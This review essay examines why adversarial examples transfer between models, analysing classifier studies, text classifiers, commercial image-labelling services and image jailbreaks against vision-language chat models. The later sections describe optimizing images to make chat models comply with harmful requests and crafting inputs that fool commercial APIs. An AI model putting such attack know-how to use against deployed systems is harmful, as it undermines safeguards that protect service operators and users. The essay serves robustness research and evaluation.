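Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of two fully connected networks that classify digits. In the direction of an attack on the surrogate, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 units from the original image on average, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 units apart. Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of five ImageNet networks around a photograph of an anemone fish and found that they also lined up well.

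Yet the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine between pairs of 0.01 to 0.04, or an angle of 88° to 89°. This was surprising because Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by suggesting that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, which should make their gradients similar too.

The two findings are compatible because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture. Suppose that two networks' scores for the true label fall by 1 for each unit a picture moves in some shared direction, and that a network changes its answer once the score has fallen by 1. Each score also has a fine ripple in a direction of its own, with a height of 0.01 but a slope of up to 10. Where the ripples are steepest, the gradients are (−1, 10, 0) and (−1, 0, 10), and the cosine between them is

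1 / (1² + 10²) ≈ 0.01.

The ripples dominate both gradients but can move each boundary by only 0.01, so both boundaries are still about one unit away in the shared direction.

Real networks are far more complicated, but some evidence fits this picture. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003, so a cosine of even 0.01 between two networks' gradients suggests that they are related. Over a long enough step, this small overlap can be enough to fool the second network. Liu and colleagues moved photographs in a straight line along one network's gradient, changing pixel values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, and fooled other networks 75% to 93% of the time. Random noise of the same size fooled them 14% to 33% of the time.

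The example also suggests why more surrogates help. Averaging the gradients of four such networks leaves the shared slope at 1 but cuts each private slope from 10 to 2.5. The cosine between the averaged gradient and the shared direction rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and with 64 networks it would be 0.62.

### Why does the wrong label change?

Networks seem to differ less in where they stop assigning the true label than in which wrong label they assign past that point. This makes an attack that aims for a specific wrong label harder to transfer than one that aims for any error.

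In the anemone fish example, the labels from all three ResNets first changed to "orange" as the picture moved along VGG-16's gradient, but differed from one another farther from the original. Within the flat slice of the input space Liu and colleagues examined, each network gave between 9 and 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so an attacker who stayed in that slice could not have produced most labels.

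They then used four networks to find a direction that leads to a chosen label. The fifth network, ResNet-101, also had a region with that label, centred on almost the same point but much smaller. These drawings cover only one photograph, but if this is typical, it explains why an attack can fool an unseen model without producing the chosen label.

The label counts cover 100 photographs. When untargeted inputs made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. Some of this agreement could arise because networks produce certain labels more often than others. ResNet-50 labelled 12% of the altered pictures "jigsaw puzzle", and VGG-16 labelled 15% that way. But if these two networks' labels had been independent, with the same label frequencies, they would have matched at most about 4% of the time. They matched 23% of the time, so the networks must have been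 responding to something in the individual pictures.

### Do the shared weaknesses come from the data?

The position of the decision boundaries explains how inputs transfer, but not why different networks have boundaries in similar places. One possible reason is that the training data push the networks towards the same solution.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that different models can share mistakes because they rely on the same feature of the data. Their attack used no surrogate model. They computed the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifted each test image by a fixed distance in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. This raised the error rate of a linear classifier from 2% to 61%, of a fully connected network from 1% to 57%, and of a convolutional network from 0.1% to 24%. All three had learned to use the difference between the averages, although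 the convolutional network relied on it less.

They also constructed a case where transfer fails. They changed two centre pixels in each digit so that the product of their values was negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A linear classifier cannot use a product, but a quadratic classifier can, and it learned to rely on this one. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other, whereas over 60% had transferred before the change. Two accurate but vulnerable classifiers therefore don't have to share weaknesses if they have learned different patterns. The dataset was artificial, and the researchers left open whether this happens with any real dataset.

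Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a more general version of this explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

- useful if E[ y · f(x) ] > 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label;
- robust if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, so that this remains true after the worst permitted change δ.

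A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might be common in photographs of frogs, but an attacker could add or erase it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so separately trained networks should learn many of the same fragile patterns.

To test whether adversarial changes contain such patterns, the researchers

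1. altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a particular wrong label, always the same one for each class (every dog might become a "frog");
2. replaced the correct label with the wrong one;
3. trained a new network on these pictures;
4. tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have called every dog a frog and almost never been right. It must have learned some real signs of a frog from the small changes to the dog images.

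The researchers repeated the training with five architectures. Those that learned more from a ResNet-50's adversarial inputs were also fooled by such inputs more often when trained normally. The theory predicts this, but five architectures and one surrogate are not much evidence.

A variant of the experiment that assigned the wrong labels at random gave higher accuracy but is less convincing. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of its 88 percentage points of accuracy. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the version with fixed wrong labels avoids this problem, because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

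Shared fragile patterns can explain partial transfer if networks learn somewhat different patterns or weight them differently. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some architectures may not learn a pattern even when it is in the data. The specific wrong labels that other networks give are harder to explain. If an attack adds patterns associated with frogs to an image of a dog, other networks should also tend to label the image "frog", yet early targeted attacks on ImageNet almost never made other networks give the target label.

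Competition between labels may explain why an attack aimed at a chosen label can fail on an unseen model even when its pattern transfers. Suppose the model gives an ordinary stop sign a score of 10 for "stop", 8 for "no entry" and 2 for "yield". An attack aimed at "yield" lowers "stop" to 6 and raises "yield" to 7, so the model answers "no entry". The pattern has transferred, but its effect is too weak to give "yield" the highest score. With a thousand labels, the chosen label has to outscore far more alternatives than with ten.

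### What do inputs that don't transfer show?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that shared patterns are only part of the story. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. He then searched for changes that made the first network give a chosen label t while the other ten kept giving the true label y, by minimising

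loss of the first network on t + average loss of the other ten on y.

The last column of the table shows how often a newly trained ResNet-18, which was not used in the search, also gave the chosen label.

| Attack and limit on the change | Success on the first network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
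| PGD, total length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

So a network has many private weaknesses within the usual budget, and an attacker who looks for them can find them. The ripples in the earlier example were too shallow to change a label, but real networks evidently have private irregularities that are large enough. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the attack found private weaknesses, even if the networks share other weaknesses.

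The result is compatible with the theory that transfer comes from shared patterns. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial inputs work this way. Nakkiran also repeated their relabelling experiment with his own inputs, and the new network scored only 2.5% on correctly labelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues took this as support for their view, since the inputs that did not transfer were also useless for training the new network.

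The low score may be only partly due to an absence of useful patterns. Nakkiran's search also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident in the true label, so it may add fragile signs of a dog to the photograph of a dog. A network trained to call this picture a frog would then learn to associate those signs with frogs too, which could lower its score.

When he repeated the original experiment with PGD, his results were also weaker than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With the limit of 8/255, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label, which matched its training data, 40.4% of the time. With the limit on total length, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Both correct rates are well above chance, so the fragile patterns are real, but how much a network relies on them depends on the set-up.

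### Do resistant networks make better surrogates?

If networks share some patterns and not others, adversarial inputs made on a surrogate should transfer best when the surrogate relies mainly on the shared ones. Training the surrogate to resist adversarial inputs might improve transfer by removing weaknesses that other networks don't have, but it could also remove fragile patterns that ordinary networks share.

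Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that targeted attacks transferred better when the surrogate was slightly resistant, meaning it could withstand only small changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and fragile features are connected, so changes that look meaningless to people can still be related to meaningful features. A slightly resistant surrogate may be a good compromise because it loses the most fragile features but keeps many of the others.

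*Defense That Attacks* reports that fully resistant surrogates increase transfer. It compares ordinary and resistant versions of four small ImageNet architectures as surrogates, using untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the unseen models' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

| Surrogates | Ordinary unseen models | Resistant unseen models |
|---|---|---|
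| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Resistant | 26.6% | 13.2% |

According to the paper, the 13.2% is a sign that resistant networks share a weakness. The comparison with 48.1% supports this, but the comparison with 26.6% does not, because the accuracies also reflect photographs the models mislabelled before the attack, and resistant models usually mislabel more of them.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) reached a different conclusion about ordinary networks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. In a study of 181 models, they ran nine untargeted attacks with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Against undefended models, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy more than the most effective defended surrogate did, by 49 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Against defended models, even the least effective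 defended surrogate lowered accuracy more than the undefended ones did, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

They also state that a defended surrogate's degree of robustness "matters little". They compared only the weakest, median and strongest defended surrogates from a public collection, so this does not mean that defending a surrogate has no effect. It also does not contradict Springer and colleagues, who studied targeted attacks and surrogates deliberately made only slightly robust.

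In both studies of untargeted attacks, resistant surrogates worked better against resistant models. The results for ordinary models differ, probably in large part because of the budget. An attack with a small budget can change fragile patterns much more easily than robust ones, but a strongly resistant surrogate mostly doesn't use fragile patterns, so it gives the attacker little information about them. A budget of 16/255 also allows changes to the more robust patterns that both kinds of network use. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used 16/255 when they measured a high transfer rate from a resistant Swin-B to ordinary networks.

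The choice of surrogates may matter too. Fenaux and colleagues used the undefended surrogates recommended in the attacks' original papers where they could. The attacks' inventors had probably chosen surrogates that worked well. *Defense That Attacks* used small networks such as MobileNetV2, whose ordinary versions may be poor surrogates.

The boundary measurements by Paiton and colleagues are compatible with this explanation. A change of length 0.5 in the closest direction fooled their ordinary ResNet-50 on all 100 photographs, but fooled a resistant version on only 28. The resistant network's boundaries were also flatter, so its gradient should better indicate where the boundary lies farther away. Attacks computed on it could therefore depend less on irregularities specific to that network, provided that the allowed change is large enough to reach other networks' boundaries.

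Researchers could test this explanation by training surrogates with gradually increasing resistance and using each one to attack the same unseen models at several budgets, with both targeted and untargeted attacks. In the meantime, anyone measuring the risk to a resistant model should include resistant surrogates, because Fenaux and colleagues found that tests using only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.7.

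## Do rates measured on local models hold for networks trained by others?

A transfer rate measured on a researcher's own networks often doesn't hold for networks that other people trained. In one test, inputs made with the same attack on the same surrogate fooled convolutional networks 68% of the time and vision transformers only 10%, although all were ImageNet classifiers. But large differences between the surrogate and the target don't always prevent transfer. Attackers have even made networks output labels of the attackers' choice when those networks had no labels in common with the surrogate.

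### The gap that local tests leave out

Meixi Zheng and colleagues split the problem into two parts in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They look at risk from the attacker's side, so a high risk means that the attack usually fails. Let S be the population that the surrogates come from and T the population that the unseen model comes from. For an altered picture x′,

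R_T(x′) = R_S(x′) + [R_T(x′) − R_S(x′)].

If the loss is 1 for a failed attack and 0 for a successful one, R_S is the failure rate on local networks and the bracketed term is the transferability gap. For example, if an altered stop sign fails to fool 20% of the networks an engineer could train and 70% of the networks in cars on the road, the gap is 50 percentage points.

Testing the sign on newly trained local networks gives an estimate of R_S. Training more of these networks makes the estimate more precise but provides no information about the gap.

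Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap cannot be large if the two populations respond similarly to adversarial inputs. For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest version of their result is

gap ≤ max |R_T(z) − R_S(z)|,

where z can be any permitted input whose surrogate risk is below a chosen limit, and x′ itself must be below that limit. The restriction is sensible, because it doesn't matter to an attacker whether the two populations disagree about inputs that fail on the surrogates. But the bound is close to circular. It limits the gap for one input by the largest gap for any comparable input, and nobody can calculate either without networks from T. The researchers accept this and use the result only as a guide to choosing varied surrogates.

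Assumptions about the overlap between the populations don't help much. If a share s of the outside networks come from the local population, and the sign fools a share p of local networks, its outside transfer probability lies between

s × p and s × p + (1 − s).

With p = 80% and s = 50%, the outside transfer probability could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and local tests can't measure s. Similarity measures such as CKA don't solve this, because they need the outputs of the outside network's neurons. Testing on even a few outside networks is much more informative. If the sign fooled none of ten drawn at random, its outside transfer probability would probably be below 26%, whatever the local rate was.

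### Different architectures

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much the unseen model's design matters. They altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on 18 networks of four types:

- convolutional networks;
- vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another;
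- spiking networks, whose neurons send a pulse only when their accumulated input passes a threshold;
- dynamic networks, which look at a small version of the picture first and examine parts of it in detail if they are unsure.

The table averages the published rates for each type, excluding the surrogate. The rates cover only inputs that fooled the surrogate. The DI attack randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step.

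| Unseen models | PGD on ResNet-50 | DI on ResNet-50 | DI on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 34% | 68% | 37% |
| Transformers | 3% | 10% | 66% |
| Spiking | 45% | 66% | 58% |
| Dynamic | 8% | 23% | 23% |

A researcher who used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested only convolutional networks would have reported a 68% transfer rate for DI, which is about seven times the rate for transformers.

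The best attack also depends on the type of unseen model. LinBP and SGM both change how the attacker calculates the surrogate's gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP succeeded more often than SGM on convolutional networks (80% vs. 71%) but less often on transformers (11% vs. 16%). Targeted attacks almost never transferred to most of the models.

There are two reasons for some caution about the high rates for spiking networks. Yu and colleagues chose photographs that all seven of their surrogates labelled correctly, but the other 11 networks may have mislabelled some of them before the attack. The spiking networks were also converted from convolutional networks, which may help explain why the two types shared so many weaknesses.

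In tests by Yu and colleagues, 5.56% of the DI inputs made on ViT-B/16 (278 photographs) fooled all 18 networks. This contradicts their statement that no single adversarial input transfers to all popular models. If success on each network had been independent of success on the others, fewer than one input in 500,000 would have fooled all 18. A few inputs transfer very widely, even between architectures, and an attacker who can choose among photographs will look for them.

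The table also shows that transfer isn't symmetric. DI inputs made on ResNet-50 fooled transformers 10% of the time, while those made on a transformer fooled convolutional networks 37% of the time. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* had already reported asymmetry across the 306 ordered pairs of 18 older ImageNet classifiers. Inputs transferred very well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2, but not well from Inception-v2 to VGG. Untargeted transfer was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths and within the DenseNet and VGG families, but could be much lower to other designs. These tests allowed changes of up to 0.3, nearly five times 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the rates within families may be lower at today's budgets.

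Because of this asymmetry, no single measure of the distance between two networks can predict the transfer rates in both directions. The rate also depends on how easy the unseen model is to fool and on how much the attack relies on weaknesses that only the surrogate has. An operator who crafts inputs on their own network and tests them on public ones therefore learns little about how well attacks crafted on public networks would transfer to their own.

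### Random forests and random noise

A rate measured on local models can also be too low. Katzir and Elovici used one neural network to make altered digits, which had a mean transfer probability of 0.08 on retrained networks and 0.74 on random forests. Someone who had tested only networks would have badly underestimated the risk to forests.

The 0.74 is probably untargeted, although Katzir and Elovici describe the results as targeted. The 0.08 is the untargeted mean from their first experiment, where the targeted mean was 0.02. The standard deviations they give for the networks also match the untargeted results.

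Random noise might also have fooled the forests. A decision tree sorts an image by comparing the brightness of particular pixels with thresholds. Most of a handwritten digit's image is black, so some of these thresholds may be close to zero, and a faint change to the background could send the image down the wrong branch. If so, the forests' errors would have little to do with weaknesses they share with the neural network.

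If 0.74 is a targeted rate, the forests gave the same wrong label as the network about three times in four. Noise is unlikely to explain that, because random errors would match only 11% of the time. If the rate is untargeted, noise remains a serious possibility. Testing the forests on the unaltered digits, and on the same digits with random noise as large as the adversarial changes, would show whether noise explains the rate.

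Katzir and Elovici took the low correlation between an input's success on networks and on forests (0.24) as a sign that the two are "practically independent". The correlation is more informative than it looks. Since no input can fool more than 100% of the forests and the average is already 74%, the published means and standard deviations limit the correlation to

0.08 × (1 − 0.74) / (0.18 × 0.37) ≈ 0.31.

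The observed value is about three quarters of that maximum. For an attacker who keeps only the inputs that fool one retrained neural network, the expected success rate on forests is

0.74 + (0.24 × 0.18 × 0.37) / 0.08 ≈ 0.94.

Keeping only the inputs that fool a neural network would raise the success rate on forests from 74% to about 94%, but keeping only those that fool one forest would raise the success rate on neural networks just from 8% to about 10%. An attacker who doesn't know the unseen model's design can therefore still learn something from a local test, provided that the local classifiers are harder to fool than the unseen model.

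### Different training images and labels

Most transfer studies use several downloaded networks trained on the same dataset, usually ImageNet. But an attacker may not have the training images of the model under attack, or even know its full list of labels. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested whether a targeted attack can work when the surrogate model was not trained on the chosen label.

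They grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "snake" and "lizard", and divided these into two sets of 15. They trained two surrogates on one set and six unseen models on the other. The attack works as follows:

1. Show the unseen model ordinary pictures from the surrogate's classes and record its answers.
2. Find a surrogate class that the unseen model often confuses with the chosen label. Pictures of lizards, for example, might often get the label "snake".
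3. Alter a photograph so that the surrogates see a lizard.
4. Show the altered photograph to the unseen model and count a success if it answers "snake".

The first step needs some queries, but the attacker makes them only once, using unaltered images. The patterns of confusion were also similar across architectures, and most were easy to guess.

In a harder version, the researchers used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, so the two sets of classes had less in common. The table gives the targeted success rates, averaged over the pairs of labels they tested, all at 16/255. One attack pushed the surrogates' final outputs towards the substitute label, and the other changed the features in their middle layers.

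| Test | Pairs of labels | Output attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classes, similar subjects | 11 | 7% | 33% |
| Separate classes, less similar subjects | 10 | 5% | 21% |
| ImageNet to Places365, same label in both | 8 | 3% | 44% |
| ImageNet to Places365, related labels | 12 | 2% | 26% |

Targeted transfer therefore doesn't require shared training images or shared labels. But these averages are too high for an arbitrary label, because the researchers picked pairs that the unseen model often confused. Success varied widely even among these pairs. Aiming at "small vehicle" produced "large vehicle" 65% of the time, while aiming at "boat" produced it only 2%. Success also depended on the original photograph. The attack aimed at "snake" succeeded with 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures.

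Causing any error was much easier. For every pair of labels in the Places365 test, the feature attack made the scene classifiers mislabel photographs at least 75% of the time. They had labelled all the original photographs correctly.

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that tests between networks trained on the same benchmark have probably given "overly optimistic" transfer rates. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show how large the overestimate is, because they did not run the same attack with surrogates trained on the unseen models' own images. A direct test would use three groups of surrogates with the same architecture: one trained on the unseen model's images, one on new images of the same classes, and one on images of different classes. Comparing their success rates would separate the effect of the images from the effect of the labels.

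### Different preprocessing

Classifiers usually convert an input to a standard form before analysing it, which can damage an adversarial change. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that resizing adversarial images could greatly reduce transfer. The paper avoided this by cropping images that were too large for the unseen model and adding a white border to those that were too small. Its published rates therefore exclude the drop in transfer that an attacker would face against a service that resizes uploads.

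Resizing weakens an attack by mixing neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack raises or lowers each pixel value by 16, with signs that vary randomly from one pixel to the next. Halving the picture's width and height replaces each block of four pixels with their average, so the changes partly cancel and their root mean square falls from 16 to 8. Changes that have the same sign over a wide area shrink much less. Compression can have a similar effect, as it did in the test by Levy, Elovici and Mirsky.

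The best comparison of preprocessing with other differences comes from *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), in which Yuan, Zheng and colleagues studied 63 classifiers that sort news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. Their attacks replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. For each unseen model, they first measured transfer from a copy that differed only in its random starting weights. They then used surrogates that differed in one other respect and calculated how far the rate fell below that baseline.

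One attack, PWWS, makes its replacements greedily, and the other uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate texts over many rounds. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

| What differs | News, PWWS | Reviews, PWWS | News, genetic | Reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
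| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation, the step that divides a text into words, parts of words or single characters, mattered most in all four tests, and architecture came second. However, the size of the drop in transfer rate depended far more on the attack. Changing the tokenisation lowered the rate by almost 30 points for PWWS and by no more than 5 for the genetic algorithm.

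Although these figures cannot be applied to images, image studies could use the same design, which few do. Subtracting the rate between retrained copies removes the loss caused by the random seed and leaves only the loss due to the difference under study.

### Different training procedures

Two networks can share their architecture, starting weights and data and still differ in how their developers trained them. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found a case in which such a difference in training was enough to stop transfer completely.

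The researchers studied more than 40 chat models that accept pictures. In each model, a vision network turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. They optimised images to make the models comply with harmful requests, and another AI model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The pixels could take any value, so these images are not adversarial inputs in the strict sense, which allows only changes within a small set limit.

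The images always worked on the model under attack but transferred little or not at all to others, even those with the same vision network or the same language model. Images made using eight surrogates at once worked on all eight but failed on every other model.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried models that were nearly identical to the surrogate.

- **More training data.** Three models had the same starting weights as the surrogate and had learned from the same data plus some extra. The image raised their harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the surrogate.
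- **More training.** After two more passes through the same data, the surrogate's own score under attack fell from 87.5% to about 40%. Without an attack it was about 30%.
- **Another order of training.** The developers of the surrogate had trained its connector and language model together. In another version with the same starting weights, they trained the connector alone first and then both parts together. The image did not transfer to that version at all.

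Attacking eight closely related models at once raised the scores of most of the remaining models almost to the maximum, but still failed on the model trained in the other order.

The researchers suggest that an image gives an attack too many options. An image of the size they used has about 10²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so an attack can easily find one that works only on its surrogates. A short string of text has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions. This can't be the whole explanation, because many attacks on ordinary classifiers at 16/255 transfer even though they also choose among an enormous number of images.

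*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a better explanation. Its experiments attacked the same family of models with text instead of images, and these attacks did transfer, especially between models built on related language models. The proposed reason is that all the models receive text in much the same form, whereas an image reaches the language model as internal signals that depend on the connector. A signal tailored to one connector may be meaningless to a language model that was trained with another. This fits the failure on the model whose connector was initialized differently, though it doesn't prove that the connector was the cause.

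It is also compatible with the high rates at which Chuan Liu and colleagues made commercial chat models mention a cat or a ship, since any model that describes pictures well has to recognize their content. Making a model obey a harmful request is a different task. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test more sophisticated attacks and don't claim that transfer between such models is impossible.

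### Commercial services

A commercial service may differ from a local network in all these ways at once. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They altered each of 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes in 180 ways, using different surrogates and nine attack methods, and sent all 36,000 altered images to each service.

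The services use their own labels and return several for each picture, so the researchers listed by hand which of each service's labels corresponded to each of the ten classes. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an error if none of the remaining labels corresponded to the true class, and a match if any corresponded to the surrogate's wrong class. A picture that received labels for both classes counted as a match but not as an error.

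The table gives the average rates for surrogates of the ResNet family. The last column is for random noise, explained below.

| Service | Errors | Matches | Errors with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The choice of service explained about 64% of the variation in the error rate, the choice of attack about another 24%, and the surrogate's depth almost none. Rates on one service were therefore a poor guide to rates on another, even with the same inputs. VGG networks were the best surrogates in the local tests in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, but they had no general advantage against the services.

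For the noise test, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated this until the surrogate mislabeled the picture, up to 1,000 times. On all four services, the noise caused more errors than the average attack. This is partly because the average includes attacks designed to make very small changes. The researchers also kept only pictures that the surrogate mislabeled with noise added, and these may be unusually easy to misclassify.

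Even so, many of the errors in the first column may have come from a general sensitivity to altered pictures, and the services may have mislabelled some photographs even before they were altered. Neither kind of error shows that a service shares weaknesses with the surrogate. Testing the services on the original photographs, and on photographs altered with noise chosen without a surrogate, would show how many of the errors could be due to transfer.

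The match rates have a similar problem. Each class corresponded to several of a service's labels, so some matches would occur by chance. Without knowing how many, we can't conclude much from a rate of 3% to 10%, though Mao and colleagues present these rates as evidence against the view that targeted attacks almost never transfer. Other researchers have reported much higher targeted rates on Google's service, using stronger attacks and different rules for counting successes.

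### Shared data and shared weights

Networks from different developers are often not fully independent, because many were trained on the same public photographs and many started from the same pretrained weights. A local test that uses such networks as both surrogates and unseen models may overstate how often adversarial inputs transfer to a network that a company trained from scratch on private data.

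The text classifiers suggest how large this effect could be. Some used ELMo, a public language network that supplies pretrained embeddings. In the news test with PWWS, inputs made on one ELMo classifier fooled other ELMo classifiers 68% of the time, while inputs made on other kinds of classifier fooled ELMo classifiers 30% to 41% of the time. The ELMo classifiers also take text as input in the same form, so the shared weights may explain only part of the difference. Sharing a simpler set of pretrained word embeddings made no consistent difference.

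Pretraining can also make the unseen model harder to fool. Yuan and colleagues found that inputs made on LSTM networks, an older design, fooled other LSTM networks 45% of the time but the pretrained BERT family only 19%. If a researcher trains every local network from scratch while companies use pretrained ones, the local rate may also overstate how often inputs transfer to the companies' networks.

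For images, Mao and colleagues found that starting the surrogate from public ImageNet weights had little effect on transfer to the services. It lowered the error rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the match rate by 2.0.

Shared weights also make a sample of networks less informative. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes 100 networks from five sets of public weights, 20 from each. If the correlation between two networks with the same starting weights is 0.5 in whether a given picture fools them, and networks with different starting weights are independent, the sample is worth only

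100 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 10

independent networks. An error bar based on 100 networks would be about three times too narrow.

High rates between related networks can still be realistic, because real systems may rely on the same public networks, as some leading defences did in the 2017 competition. If a picture fools 90% of the networks that share the surrogate's starting weights and 20% of the rest, its transfer probability is 41% when 30% of companies use those weights and 76% when 80% do. Researchers can measure both rates separately on local networks, though the accuracy of the second depends on how well their other networks represent the companies'. They need data from outside the laboratory to know what share of companies use the weights.
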